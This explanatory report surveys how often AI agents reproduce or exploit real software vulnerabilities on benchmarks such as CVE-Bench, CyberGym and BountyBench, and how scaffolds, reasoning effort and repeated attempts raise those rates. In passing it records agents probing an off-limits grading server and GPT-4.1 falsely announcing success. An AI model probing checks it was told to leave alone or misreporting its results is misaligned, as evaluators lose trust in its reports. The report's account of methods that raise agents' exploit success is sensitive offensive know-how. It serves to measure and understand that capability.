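# How often AI agents succeed on benchmarks of real software vulnerabilities: results published in 2025 and 2026

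## What the benchmarks ask and how a success rate is counted

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use to crash it, read its data or take control of it. Someone who reports a vulnerability can ask for a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, whose entries are called CVEs. The usual fix is a patch, a change to the code that removes the mistake.

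In the last two years, researchers have turned already patched flaws into tests for AI agents. They rebuild the software as it was before the patch, give an agent access to it, and record whether it can trigger or exploit the flaw. The success rate is the share of flaws the agent triggers or exploits.

Most published scores come from two benchmarks. *CVE-Bench*, by Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025), mostly at the University of Illinois, contains 40 flaws in web applications. *CyberGym*, by Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at UC Berkeley, contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects, nearly all written in C or C++. When CyberGym came out, the best agent solved about 20 percent of its tasks. By April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 83.1 percent, according to *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, a blog post by the security company depthfirst. How much of that rise reflects greater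 skill depends on what counted as a task, a success and an attempt.

### The parts of a test

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, usually a command line. The model proposes a command, the software around it runs the command and returns the output, and the model picks the next one. That software is the scaffold, which some developers call a harness, and it includes the prompts, the tools, the memory of earlier steps, the rules for retrying and sometimes helper models. Zhu and colleagues ran GPT-4o in three scaffolds: a simple loop of acting and observing, a system in which supervisor agents hand work to specialists, and AutoGPT, which makes the model criticise its own plan before each step.

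A budget caps each run in tokens, steps, time or money. Zhu and colleagues allowed 30 rounds per task, and Wang and colleagues allowed 100. When Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds, they set the limits so that a task cost about $2.

The flawed software sits in a container, which packages a program with the exact libraries and settings it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine. Building a container for an old program, such as one from 2018, is difficult. Mei, Del Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *ARVO*, an archive of reproducible open-source flaws, found that 63 percent of the old versions they tried would not build with existing tools, because libraries had changed or download addresses no longer worked. Their method, which restores every component to its version at the time, reproduced 81 percent.

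A proof of concept, or PoC, is an input that demonstrates a flaw, such as a malformed image file that makes an image viewer crash. A working exploit does more than cause a crash, for instance by running code the attacker chose. Testing the two requires different builds of the same program. CyberGym's programs contain sanitizers, checks that halt the program at the first illegal use of memory and print a report. Sanitizers make crashes easy to detect, but they also stop an attack from going further. *ExploitGym* (2026), a suite that reuses CyberGym flaws and requires working exploits, therefore recompiled the programs with the sanitizers off.

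Earlier tests of hacking ability relied mostly on capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, contest problems solved by finding a hidden string, the flag. Puzzle authors plant a weakness for contestants to find, whereas the historical flaws were accidental and are surrounded by a lot of irrelevant code. The median CyberGym task comes with 1,117 files and 387,491 lines of code, and the median patch changes seven lines. Web applications also require more exploration than CTF puzzles. Zhu and colleagues think this partly explains the weak results of a scaffold written for CTF puzzles, which suits tasks with one clear target.

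Grading also differs. A grader can simply check whether a flag is correct, but many inputs can trigger the same memory error, so the grader has to run the attack and see what happens. When Wang and colleagues tested two CTF scaffolds on CyberGym, they had to make their server return a flag whenever the program crashed, because those scaffolds were built to look for one.

### CVE-Bench

Zhu and colleagues started with the CVEs published between May 1 and June 14, 2024, and kept the 40 that they could reproduce, that were in free, open-source web applications, and that did not depend on a particular operating system. All are rated "critical", with a severity score of at least 9.0 out of 10. Twelve are in content management software, largely WordPress and its plug-ins, and seven are in AI software. A person needed 5 to 24 hours to set up and reproduce each one. Each task includes a reference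 attack, which proves that the task can be solved.

In a typical task one container runs the web application, another runs its database, and a grading program sits beside the application. An attempt succeeds if it brings about any one of eight outcomes:

- the site stops responding (denial of service);
- the agent obtains files from the server;
- the agent creates a file on the server;
- the agent changes the database;
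- the agent reads a secret table in the database;
- the agent logs in as administrator without authorization;
- an ordinary account gains higher privileges;
- the server sends a request to a forbidden address.

Only 24 of the applications have a login page and a separate database, so not every outcome is possible in every task. The rules forbid attacks on the grader and brute-force password guessing.

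There are two prompts. The zero-day prompt gives the agent the application's address and the list of goals, and the agent must find a weakness itself. The one-day prompt adds the flaw's public description from the National Vulnerability Database, which the US government maintains. "Zero-day" normally means a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, but every flaw here is public, and the label describes only what the agent knows at the start.

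The grader checks the outcome of an attack, not which flaw the agent used. In one task, the agent got into a payroll application through an easier weakness than the catalogued one, and the attempt counted. A CVE-Bench success shows that the agent broke into the application, usually but not always by exploiting the catalogued CVE. The grader can also miss real damage, because attacks score nothing if their effects fall outside the eight outcomes, which Zhu and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

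### CyberGym

CyberGym's flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by fuzzing, or feeding programs huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. For each flaw, the service stores the input that caused the crash and keeps checking whether the developers have fixed it. Wang and colleagues took 1,368 flaws from ARVO, which packages OSS-Fuzz findings in containers, and added 139 newer ones. The flaws were disclosed between January 2017 and April 2025.

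The text descriptions come from the short notes that programmers attach to their bug fixes. Wang and colleagues discarded notes that were too vague and had GPT-4.1 rewrite the rest as descriptions of the flaws. The median description is 24 words long. Experts checked 150 of these descriptions and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw. If that 4 percent holds across the suite, about 60 tasks are harder than intended and perhaps unfair.

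To grade a PoC, the researchers check that it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. The second check ties the crash to the flaw that the patch removed. Without it, an agent could succeed by triggering a different bug, which happens often. Wang and colleagues counted 759 PoCs that still crashed the patched version. A few of these exposed previously unreported flaws, but none counted as a success.

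The agent sees only the result on the unpatched program. It can submit as many inputs as its budget allows but is instructed to stop at the first crash, so it can fail even after causing a real crash.

CyberGym has four difficulty levels, and the numbering runs opposite to what most people would guess, since a higher level is easier:

- Level 0: the agent receives only the unpatched source code.
- Level 1: the agent also receives the text description. This is the main task, and nearly all published scores refer to it.
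- Level 2: the agent also receives the crash report from a known PoC, which names the functions and line numbers involved.
- Level 3: the agent also receives the patch and the patched source code.

In CVE-Bench's terms, Level 1 is a one-day prompt and Level 0 is a zero-day prompt. Wang and colleagues instead use "one-day" for Level 3, where the agent can study the patch as an attacker would in the days after its release. Level 1 does not test discovery, because someone has already found the flaw and the description usually gives its rough location.

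Few of CyberGym's 1,507 flaws are likely to have a CVE number. Wang and colleagues break the flaws down by project and crash type, not by CVE, so the share has to be estimated from related datasets. Mei and colleagues could link 221 of ARVO's 6,138 flaws (3.6 percent) to a CVE. At that rate, about 50 of the 1,368 tasks that CyberGym took from ARVO would have one. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found CVEs for 98 of more than 20,000 OSS-Fuzz bugs, though that total includes bugs that don't affect security, and the search was conservative. It is therefore wrong to call a CyberGym score "the share of CVEs solved", even though the flaws are real.

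CyberGym and CVE-Bench barely overlap, so an agent might do well on one and badly on the other. CyberGym covers memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs, and an agent succeeds by causing a crash. CVE-Bench covers web applications, and a success is usually some gain for the attacker.

### One attempt or several

An attempt is one run, from a fresh start until the agent stops or the budget runs out, however many inputs it submits on the way. Language models choose their output partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Evaluators account for this with pass@1, the average success rate of a single attempt, or pass@k, the share of tasks the agent solves at least once in k attempts. An evaluator who runs every task five times can report either pass@1 or pass@5 from the same data, and pass@5 is never lower than pass@1.

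If an agent solves task i with probability p_i on each of k independent attempts, its chance of solving the task at least once is 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. The expected pass@k is the average of this chance over all tasks.

In a hypothetical suite of 40 tasks, an agent solves ten with probability 0.9 per attempt, solves another ten with probability 0.2, and never solves the other twenty.

| Attempts per task | Expected solves, ten tasks at 0.9 | Expected solves, ten tasks at 0.2 | Expected solves, twenty tasks at 0 | Score |
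|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 27.5% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 0 | 41.8% |
| 12 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 0 | 48.3% |

The agent is the same in every row. Most of the gain comes from the ten tasks it solves only occasionally, and the score cannot exceed 50 percent however many attempts the agent gets.

Pass@1 alone also does not determine pass@k. An agent that solved each of the 40 tasks with probability 0.275 would have the same pass@1 of 27.5 percent, but its pass@5 would be about 80 percent and its pass@12 about 98 percent. Without results for each task, a reader cannot rank two agents by comparing one's pass@1 with the other's pass@5.

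Pass@1 is the better guide to what a user gets from running the agent once, but pass@12 better reflects the chance of success for an attacker who can run it a dozen times and tell when a run has worked.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's tasks are a sample of the vulnerabilities it is meant to represent, and a small sample gives a noisy score. If an agent has a true success rate p on n independently drawn tasks, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). At p = 50 percent, the standard error is 7.9 percentage points for CVE-Bench's 40 tasks and 1.3 for CyberGym's 1,507. Wang and colleagues also offer a random subset of 300 CyberGym tasks for evaluators with less money, for which the standard error is 2.9 points.

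The usual 95 percent range extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. A score of 50 percent on 40 tasks is therefore compatible with a true rate of about 34 to 66 percent, while the same score on 1,507 tasks is compatible with about 47 to 53 percent. If two agents attempt different sets of 40 tasks, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 11 points. It is usually smaller if both attempt the same 40, because tasks that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for the other.

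An agent's success rate varies by chance from run to run, even on the same tasks. If the agent in the table above ran the same 40 tasks again, its success rate would typically be about 4 percentage points away from its average of 27.5 percent.

CyberGym's real error is somewhat more than 1.3 points, because the formula assumes that the tasks are independent. Ten projects supply 37.6 percent of them, and one, GNU Binutils, supplies 103. An agent that can handle one project's file formats will probably solve several of that project's tasks, so the results are correlated. The error is still much smaller than CVE-Bench's. A larger suite does not, however, remove differences caused by two evaluators running their tests under different conditions.

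### Before comparing two scores

A reader who wants to set one published score against another needs to know the following about both.

- Which suite, and which version of it. Wang and colleagues replaced the patched program in 18 CyberGym tasks after agents showed that the original fix was incomplete, and CVE-Bench's scoring also changed after its release. Similar names can hide different tests: *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) is a separate suite, and Vals AI, which tests models independently, bases part of its CyberBench on CyberGym's method but withholds the description of the flaw.
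- The prompt setting: one-day or zero-day, or the CyberGym level.
- The tasks run. Some evaluators use the whole suite, others a subset, and a subset that somebody picked by hand is worth less than a random one.
- The number of attempts per task, and whether the score is their average or counts any success.
- The budget per attempt. An agent that stops after 30 steps may have been close.
- The scaffold, including any helper models and security tools.
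- Whether safeguards were on. A developer who wants to know what a model can do may disable its refusals and misuse filters, and the public version may then score lower.
- Internet access. The flaws and their patches are public, so an agent with an open connection may be able to look up the answer. It can also fetch tools: in one CyberGym run that Wang and colleagues describe, the agent found that a file viewer was missing, installed it and went on to solve the task.

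## First results from the benchmarks' own authors

The first scores on CVE-Bench and CyberGym, published by the researchers who built the benchmarks, were low. The best agents broke into about one in ten of CVE-Bench's web applications, and the strongest of eleven models reproduced fewer than one in five of CyberGym's vulnerabilities. The best scores are now several times higher. The security company TrendAI reports 84.5 percent on CyberGym for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and claims 97 percent for its own system.

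Both teams spent about $2 or less per task in their main tests, which matters because later claims of progress are measured against these early figures.

### CVE-Bench: one model in three scaffolds

Zhu and colleagues released CVE-Bench in March 2025. They tested one model, the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, in three scaffolds. Cy-Agent, the simple loop, comes from a CTF benchmark called Cybench. T-Agent is the team of supervisors and specialists, and the third scaffold is AutoGPT. Each agent made five attempts at every task under each prompt, with a limit of 30 steps, twice Cybench's default. A task cost between $0.60 and $1.70 on average.

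A table of published results in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a later paper on hacking agents that improve themselves, has the best rates that any of the three agents reached:

| Prompt | Best pass@1 | Best pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| One-day | 7.0% | 12.5% |

In a suite of 40 tasks, 10 percent is four tasks and 12.5 percent is five. The figures in the original paper are less consistent. Zhu and colleagues give a headline result of 13 percent, which is 12.5 rounded up, but in their conclusion they put the zero-day rate at 13 percent and the one-day rate at 25 percent. Daniel Kang, who presented the work in April 2025, gave about 10 percent without the description and about 15 percent with it. The abstract, conference slides and talk all roughly match the table, and none of them supports the 25 percent figure.

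Kang also compared the 10 percent with 60 percent on less realistic tests. He worried that the vulnerabilities in those tests were not representative. CVE-Bench takes its vulnerabilities from a fixed six-week window, which leaves less room for picking easy ones.

### Why the description helped so little

With five attempts per task, an agent given a description of the flaw solves only one more task in the table than an agent without one, and with a single attempt it does slightly worse. A description should help much more than that, and chance is part of the explanation. If pass@1 averages all five runs, 8 percent means 16 successes in 200 runs and 7 percent means 14, and a difference of two runs is too small to show whether descriptions help or hurt.

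The two prompts also set different tasks. The zero-day prompt lets the agent use any weakness that leads to one of the eight outcomes. The one-day prompt tells it to exploit the described flaw, which may be harder to exploit than others in the same application. AutoGPT had a higher pass@5 without the description than with it, and Zhu and colleagues found from its logs that it had targeted easier flaws than the catalogued ones. Their worked example, the payroll application, fits this explanation less well, because the agent had the description in that run and still got in another way.

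The descriptions were also often brief and general. An agent that sees an application only from the outside still has to find the right page, meet conditions such as having an account, and build a request that works. Later results with GPT-4o in *AXE* (2026) support this explanation. Agents that received no information about the flaw solved 7.5 percent of CVE-Bench's tasks at pass@1 and 10 percent at pass@5, about the same as in the original test. The rates rose to 25 and 30 percent when agents received the suspected type of flaw, its location in the source code and the code itself. Some of that gain may come from an additional agent that explored the code, but a single agent with the same information still reached 15 and 17.5 percent.

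Misunderstanding the flaw was the most common reason GPT-4o failed, even when it had the flaw's location. *AXE* classified 25 failed runs and found this problem in 15. In four of those 15, the official category or description had misled the agent.

Tools helped in a way that the descriptions did not. Zhu and colleagues gave T-Agent access to sqlmap, a free program that tests websites for SQL injection. This common flaw lets an outsider send commands to a site's database. Reading the database accounted for 68 percent of T-Agent's successes with the zero-day prompt and 30 percent with the one-day prompt. AutoGPT had no successes of that kind. T-Agent used sqlmap poorly, though. In one run, sqlmap had already confirmed a weakness when the supervisor agent told its team to write the attack by hand, and 12 attempts failed before the team went back to sqlmap.

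Cy-Agent also tended to waste effort scanning every port on the target machine, even though the prompt named the right one. Some agents wasted effort studying the grading server, which was off limits. With the one-day prompt, Cy-Agent solved one of 40 tasks in five attempts.

### CyberGym: eleven models in one scaffold

CyberGym's main comparison tests eleven models in one scaffold, whereas CVE-Bench's first results compare scaffolds running the same model. Wang and colleagues published CyberGym in June 2025 and later revised the paper to add GPT-5, which came out that August. All the models ran in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for software development, under the 100-step limit. To save money, they switched off the extended reasoning that some models do before they act. GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting, and o4-mini, whose reasoning cannot be switched off, ran at medium. A run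 over the whole suite cost about $3,000.

In the table below, the counts for the middle four models come from the team's test for memorised answers, which found no significant effect. Each model has one result per task.

| Model | Level 1 tasks solved, of 1,507 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | about 270 | 17.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 180 | 11.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 141 | 9.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 117 | 7.8% |
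| o4-mini | 37 | 2.5% |
| Three models tuned for software engineering | at most about 30 each | 2.0% or less |

Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3 also finished below GPT-4.1.

The three tuned models are SWE-Gym-32B, R2E-Gym-32B and OpenHands-LM-32B. Their developers trained them for SWE-bench, a test in which a model repairs reported bugs in open-source projects, using the same scaffold as Wang and colleagues. Wang and colleagues conclude that skill at SWE-bench does not carry over to CyberGym. That may be right, but the tuned models are also much smaller than Qwen3, with 32 billion parameters each against its 235 billion, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of narrow training from the effect of size.

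Together, the eleven models solved 27.2 percent of the tasks, or about 410, including around 140 that Sonnet 4 had failed. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models succeed on different tasks. Some of the gain must also be luck, since eleven attempts by Sonnet 4 alone would have solved more tasks than one attempt did. The experiment didn't measure how many more.

### How much the agent knows about the flaw

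Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 at all four of CyberGym's information levels. It reproduced 3.5 percent of the flaws when given only the source code (Level 0) and 9.4 percent when also given the text description (Level 1). Adding the crash report and then the patch raised the rate well above 9.4 percent.

A 24-word description nearly tripled the success rate on CyberGym, while CVE-Bench's descriptions made hardly any difference. The grading rules probably explain much of the contrast. CyberGym counts only the patched flaw, so an agent without a description can find a different, real bug and get no credit. Descriptions seem to help less with the 142 flaws that became public after the end of GPT-4.1's training data. GPT-4.1 reproduced five of them without the description and eight with it, but those counts are too small to support a firm conclusion.

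Because of that grading rule, the 3.5 percent understates how often the agent finds some flaw. To measure discovery more directly, Wang and colleagues ran agents on the latest versions of 431 open-source projects, with no list of known flaws to match. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which the team confirmed 7 previously unknown vulnerabilities. GPT-5, this time with high reasoning effort, caused 56 crashes, from which the team confirmed 22. Four vulnerabilities appear in both totals. Wang and colleagues argue that CyberGym is a reliable proxy for real-world ability because GPT-5 at high effort also beats GPT-4.1 on the benchmark. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

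### What made CyberGym tasks hard

Agents tended to fail when the required input was long. The reference PoC, the input that originally crashed the program, has a median length of 259 bytes. Agents did best on tasks where it was under 10 bytes. They solved only around 10 percent of the tasks where it was over 100 bytes, which make up 65.7 percent of the suite. If that rate holds for Sonnet 4, the model solved roughly a third of the remaining tasks.

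A long PoC usually means that the program reads a complicated format. The flawed code may run only after the file passes many checks, so the agent has to work out from the source code how to build a file that is valid except in one place. The kind of memory error mattered less. Across the ten most common crash types, Sonnet 4's success rate ranged from 10.6 to 25.0 percent.

Reproducing a flaw from a public report is also slow for people. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which security experts needed about five hours to do it.

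Many runs failed for more ordinary reasons. In about 30 percent of its Level 1 runs, GPT-4.1 stopped early, either giving up or wrongly announcing success. In about a fifth of runs, it typed out very long inputs character by character instead of generating them with a one-line script, and often hit its output limit. It also searched for files about 30 times per run, and about eight of those searches failed. At Level 3, where it had the patch, it still made 27 searches per run, of which 10 failed.

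### BountyBench

*BountyBench* (2025) uses 40 vulnerabilities for which companies paid outsiders rewards, known as bug bounties, of $10 to $30,485. According to Menders, one of the researchers who built it, the team gave five agents up to three attempts per task. Two were the commercial coding tools Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, and the others were custom agents that ran GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When the agents had to find flaws without any hint, Claude Code, one of the top performers, found two (5 percent), which had earned their original finders $1,350.

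The team then added information in steps, as Wang and colleagues did. One agent exploited 2 of the 40 flaws with no information and 3 when it knew the general type of weakness. It exploited 10 when it also had the title of the bounty report, and 23, or 57.5 percent, when it had the full report. Naming the type of weakness made almost no difference, as with CVE-Bench's brief descriptions. Results from three attempts at a task are also noisy. In at least two cases, the agent succeeded with the title but failed with the full report.

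### Equal treatment and its costs

Outsiders can check these studies, unlike many later results. Zhu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues released their tasks and code, and their papers include the prompts, step limits and model versions. Neither team was promoting a model of its own. All eleven models faced the same CyberGym tasks in the same scaffold, so a reader can compare them without wondering whether one had a much larger budget.

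However, identical settings do not suit every model equally. The OpenHands scaffold has no human to answer questions, but o4-mini often stopped to ask for confirmation, which ended the run and partly explains its score of 2.5 percent. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored below GPT-4.1, but at high effort it scored 22.0 percent on a 300-task subset, the best result in the paper. A developer testing its own model would presumably have fixed the confirmation problem quickly and avoided the minimal reasoning setting.

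The effect of the step limit is harder to judge. Nearly half of Sonnet 4's CyberGym runs ended between steps 80 and 100 without a success. Most successes came between steps 20 and 80, peaking between 20 and 50, and Wang and colleagues infer that 100 steps is enough for most of the solvable tasks. That is reasonable for that model in that scaffold, but the model might have solved some of the remaining tasks with more steps. The agent also had a cap of 2,048 output tokens, which a single long input could exhaust.

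GPT-4o had about a dollar's worth of computing for each CVE-Bench flaw, which had taken a person hours to reproduce. An attacker with a particular target would spend far more, and so would a company trying to find its own flaws first. The early success rates therefore describe cheap, general-purpose agents in 2025, and they are more likely to understate than overstate what the same models could have done with more effort behind them.

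The small suites also leave a wide margin of error. At a success rate of 10 percent, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points for CVE-Bench and BountyBench, which have 40 tasks each. It is 2.1 points for SEC-bench and 0.8 points for CyberGym. SEC-bench is another 2025 suite of real flaws, with 200 tasks from 29 projects. CVE-Bench's four successes out of 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 3 to 24 percent. One grading mistake in a 40-task suite moves the score by 2.5 points.

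## Controlled comparisons of scaffold, budget and repeated attempts

When a newer agent scores higher than an older one on the same benchmark, the gain may come from a better model, a better scaffold, or more reasoning, money or attempts. Several research teams have tried to separate these causes by keeping the model fixed and changing something else. In most cases they tested a system they had built themselves, and some of the test sets are small. The effects ranged from almost no difference to nearly tripling a model's score.

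### Reasoning effort

Wang and colleagues ran four models on CyberGym's 300-task subset, first with extended reasoning off or at its minimum and then with it on. They kept the 100-step limit but allowed more output tokens in the second run.

GPT-5's success rate rose from 7.7 percent with minimal reasoning (about 23 tasks) to 22.0 percent with high reasoning (about 66 tasks). Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-235B improved only modestly. GPT-5's gain of 14 percentage points is larger than the 8.5-point gap between Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 in the main comparison.

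Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5 behaves the same way on other benchmarks. OpenAI probably designed the model to reason before acting, so the minimal setting removes reasoning it depends on, while the two Claude models already work well without extended reasoning. The effect of reasoning effort therefore differs between models, and no single adjustment applies to every model's score.

### Repeated attempts

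Running the same agent more times is the simplest way to raise its score. According to Anthropic's blog post *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced 28.9 percent of CyberGym's vulnerabilities with one attempt per task and a $2 limit. With 30 attempts per task and no cost limit, it reproduced 66.7 percent, for about $45 per task. Each attempt cost about $1.50 on average, so the extra attempts probably mattered more than removing the limit. Repetition raised the discovery rate by a larger factor, with Sonnet 4.5 finding previously unknown vulnerabilities in 5 percent of cases with one attempt and in more than 33 percent of projects with 30.

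Sonnet 4.5 failed all 30 attempts on about a third of the tasks. An agent with a 10 percent chance per attempt would solve a task within 30 attempts 96 percent of the time, so Sonnet 4.5's chance must have been much lower than 10 percent on nearly all of these tasks.

*CyberEvolver*, a paper from Fudan University, reports much less benefit from repetition on CVE-Bench 2.1. It tested four models with publicly accessible weights or interfaces. A deliberately simple agent, called the seed agent, made 16 independent attempts at every task. The last column of the table shows the results of the paper's own method, which changes the scaffold between attempts.

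| Prompt and model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | Scaffold revised, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Zero-day, Kimi-K2.5 | 18.3% | 19.8% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Zero-day, MiniMax-M2.5 | 13.4% | 16.9% | 17.5% | 27.5% |
| Zero-day, Qwen3-235B | 14.7% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| One-day, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 16.9% | 24.8% | 27.5% | 32.5% |
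| One-day, Kimi-K2.5 | 26.1% | 34.5% | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| One-day, MiniMax-M2.5 | 15.8% | 24.6% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| One-day, Qwen3-235B | 16.8% | 24.2% | 27.5% | 32.5% |

Dividing pass@1 by pass@16 gives an agent's average success rate on the tasks it solved at least once. With the zero-day prompt, Kimi-K2.5 solved eight tasks at least once and succeeded on them in nine attempts out of ten on average, so more attempts added little. With the one-day prompt, it solved 15 tasks at least once and succeeded on them in about seven attempts out of ten, and repeated attempts raised its score by 11 points. The same calculation for Sonnet 4.5 on CyberGym gives about four attempts out of ten, so 30 attempts more than doubled its score.

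The Fudan researchers conclude that the seed agent's success rate levels off after four attempts. Across all their benchmarks, including CTF puzzles and penetration tests, going from 4 attempts to 16 added only 1.4 points on average. On CVE-Bench with the one-day prompt, it added 3.6 points, and 5.4 for MiniMax-M2.5, so success rates there were still rising, though more slowly.

It is unclear why the two suites differ so much, since they involve different models and scaffolds as well as different flaws. An agent on CyberGym has the source code and may read a different part of a large program on each attempt, while on CVE-Bench it sees a web application only from outside and may keep finding the same few weak points.

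### Revising the scaffold between attempts

CyberEvolver starts with the same seed agent. After a failed attempt, a model summarises the log, works out what went wrong and scores how far the attempt got. It then edits the agent's instructions, its handling of tool output and its library of notes. Several edited versions try the same target, and the search continues from the most promising ones until the first success or the 16th attempt.

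CyberEvolver gets at most 16 attempts, and the seed agent gets 16. With the zero-day prompt, which doesn't describe the flaw, the four models' average success rate is 16.9 percent with the seed agent and 30.6 percent with the revised scaffolds. With the one-day prompt, which does describe it, the averages are 30.6 and 37.5 percent. Revising the scaffold without a description of the flaw therefore raised the average about as much as giving the seed agent the description.

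The gain for a single model can be only a few tasks. Kimi-K2.5's rise from 37.5 to 45.0 percent is three tasks out of 40, and the smallest gains in the table are two tasks. But results were better with revision in all eight comparisons, which would be unlikely if it made no difference.

CyberEvolver also used 17.5 percent fewer tokens on average than 16 plain attempts. Some of that saving may come from its stopping rule, because the seed agent ran 16 times on every target even if an earlier attempt had succeeded.

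The comparison with agents designed by people is less even, because the Fudan researchers gave those agents only four attempts per task. They reasoned that further attempts add little to a fixed scaffold, but had shown this only for the seed agent. With Kimi-K2.5 and the zero-day prompt, T-Agent, the team of supervisors and specialists from the original CVE-Bench tests, reached 35.0 percent in four attempts. CyberEvolver reached 37.5 percent in up to 16 attempts, solving one more task. T-Agent ran in its default configuration and may have used a larger budget per attempt than the single agents, which stopped after 30 steps.

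T-Agent's advantage over the seed agent, with four attempts each, also depends on the prompt. T-Agent averaged 23.8 percent and the seed agent 16.6 percent with the zero-day prompt, but the averages were 28.1 and 27.0 percent with the one-day prompt. A team of agents seems to help most when the agents still have to find the flaw.

Comparing CyberEvolver with two other methods that learn from failed attempts is a fairer test, because they had the same number of attempts. All three methods solved more tasks than plain repeated attempts, but the gain depended on the method. With Kimi-K2.5 and the zero-day prompt, 16 plain attempts solved 20.0 percent of tasks. HGM, a method for rewriting coding agents, solved 25.0 percent. ACE, which keeps a written playbook of lessons, solved 27.5 percent when it kept a separate playbook for each target. CyberEvolver solved 37.5 percent.

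### Four scaffolds with one model

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 on CyberGym in four existing scaffolds, at about $2 per task. Two were programming tools, OpenHands and Codex CLI, and two were CTF scaffolds, EnIGMA and the Cybench agent. Their success rates were similar, although the scaffolds behaved differently. OpenHands chained several shell commands in one step, while the CTF agents more often wrote Python scripts.

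Counting a task as solved if any of the four scaffolds solved it gives a success rate of 18.4 percent, nearly twice that of the best single scaffold. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the scaffolds complement one another.

If each of the four scaffolds solved about 9.3 percent of the tasks and they all solved the same ones, their combined rate would also be 9.3 percent. If their successes were independent, it would be about 32 percent. The actual combined rate is between the two, which means that on average about two of the four scaffolds solved each task that any of them solved.

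As with the combined score of the eleven models, luck explains part of this gain, and the experiment did not run one scaffold four times as a control. The CVE-Bench table gives a rough estimate of the effect of repeated attempts, since four attempts by the same agent solved 2 to 56 percent more tasks than one attempt. On CyberGym, four scaffolds together solved nearly 100 percent more tasks than the best one alone, so using different scaffolds probably helped beyond the effect of extra attempts. This comparison is only suggestive because the models and suites differ.

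Raising the budget from $2 to $8 per task could have nearly doubled GPT-4.1's result with the same model and scaffold.

### Scaffolds built for the task

Studies of scaffolds written specifically for reproducing flaws suggest that the choice of scaffold matters, although the four scaffolds had similar scores.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction*, present a system called Cve2PoC. A planner reads the CVE description and the code and writes an attack plan, an executor writes and runs the proof of concept (PoC), and a third part decides whether a failure came from the code or the plan. Faulty code goes back to the executor, and a faulty plan goes back to the planner. The researchers argue that ordinary agents waste effort polishing code for a plan that can't work.

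One study compared Cve2PoC with three other agents, all running the same model, DeepSeek-V3.2. CAI is a scaffold for offensive security, and PoCGen is a specialist tool for flaws in npm packages, which are shared JavaScript libraries. SecBench.js is a set of npm flaws, and PatchEval covers flaws in Go, JavaScript and Python.

| Agent | SecBench.js, 387 flaws | Tokens | PatchEval, 230 flaws | Tokens |
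|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cve2PoC | 82.9% | 6.1 million | 54.3% | 10.0 million |
| CAI | 71.6% | 96.0 million | 33.9% | 98.6 million |
| OpenHands | 55.8% | 17.3 million | 22.2% | 101.3 million |
| PoCGen | 7.8% | 13.2 million | not run | not run |

Cve2PoC did best on both sets and used the fewest tokens. When Liu and colleagues removed the planner, Cve2PoC's score on SecBench.js fell to 53.7 percent, slightly below OpenHands. When they instead removed the part that diagnoses failures, the score fell to 59.7 percent. CAI did better on one kind of flaw, path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. It solved 71.2 percent of those, against 46.2 percent for Cve2PoC.

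These margins may be overstated. PoCGen scored 7.8 percent, far below the 77 percent that Liu and colleagues cite from earlier work on npm packages. The benchmark and model may differ, but a drop that large suggests the rival systems may have run badly in this setup.

The grading is also weaker than CyberGym's. Liu and colleagues' checker tests whether the PoC ran without errors, then searches its output for success messages and other signs of an attack, and asks a language model to judge unclear cases. Cve2PoC writes such success messages into its own PoCs. None of the three checks runs the PoC against the patched program, although Liu and colleagues list that test elsewhere in describing the system. Cve2PoC's advantage over general agents is probably real, but it may be smaller than 11 to 32 points.

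In its GPT-4o experiments, *AXE* used a stricter grader, CVE-Bench's own outcome tests, and a better-matched baseline, a single agent with the same information, tools and number of steps as the team of specialised agents. At pass@5, the team solved 12 tasks (30 percent), including all 7 (17.5 percent) that the single agent solved.

Each run allowed up to five rounds of planning and attacking. Every success by the single agent came in its first round, while the team needed 1.67 rounds on average. So part of the team's advantage came from recovering after a failed round. CyberEvolver's revisions offer a similar chance to recover, but between attempts rather than within one.

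Information about the flaw still mattered at least as much as the division of labour. It raised the team's pass@5 by 20 points, compared with a 12.5-point gain from specialisation. The two effects overlap, so the gains cannot be added.

### depthfirst's 90 percent improvement

The best-known claim that scaffolds improve results on CyberGym comes from depthfirst, a company that sells an automated security system. In its blog post *Agent Capability Is a System Design Problem*, the company reports a success rate of about 53 percent, which it describes as a 90 percent improvement on the state of the art. That rate is about 1.9 times the 28 percent that Anthropic had published for Sonnet 4.5, which depthfirst used as the baseline.

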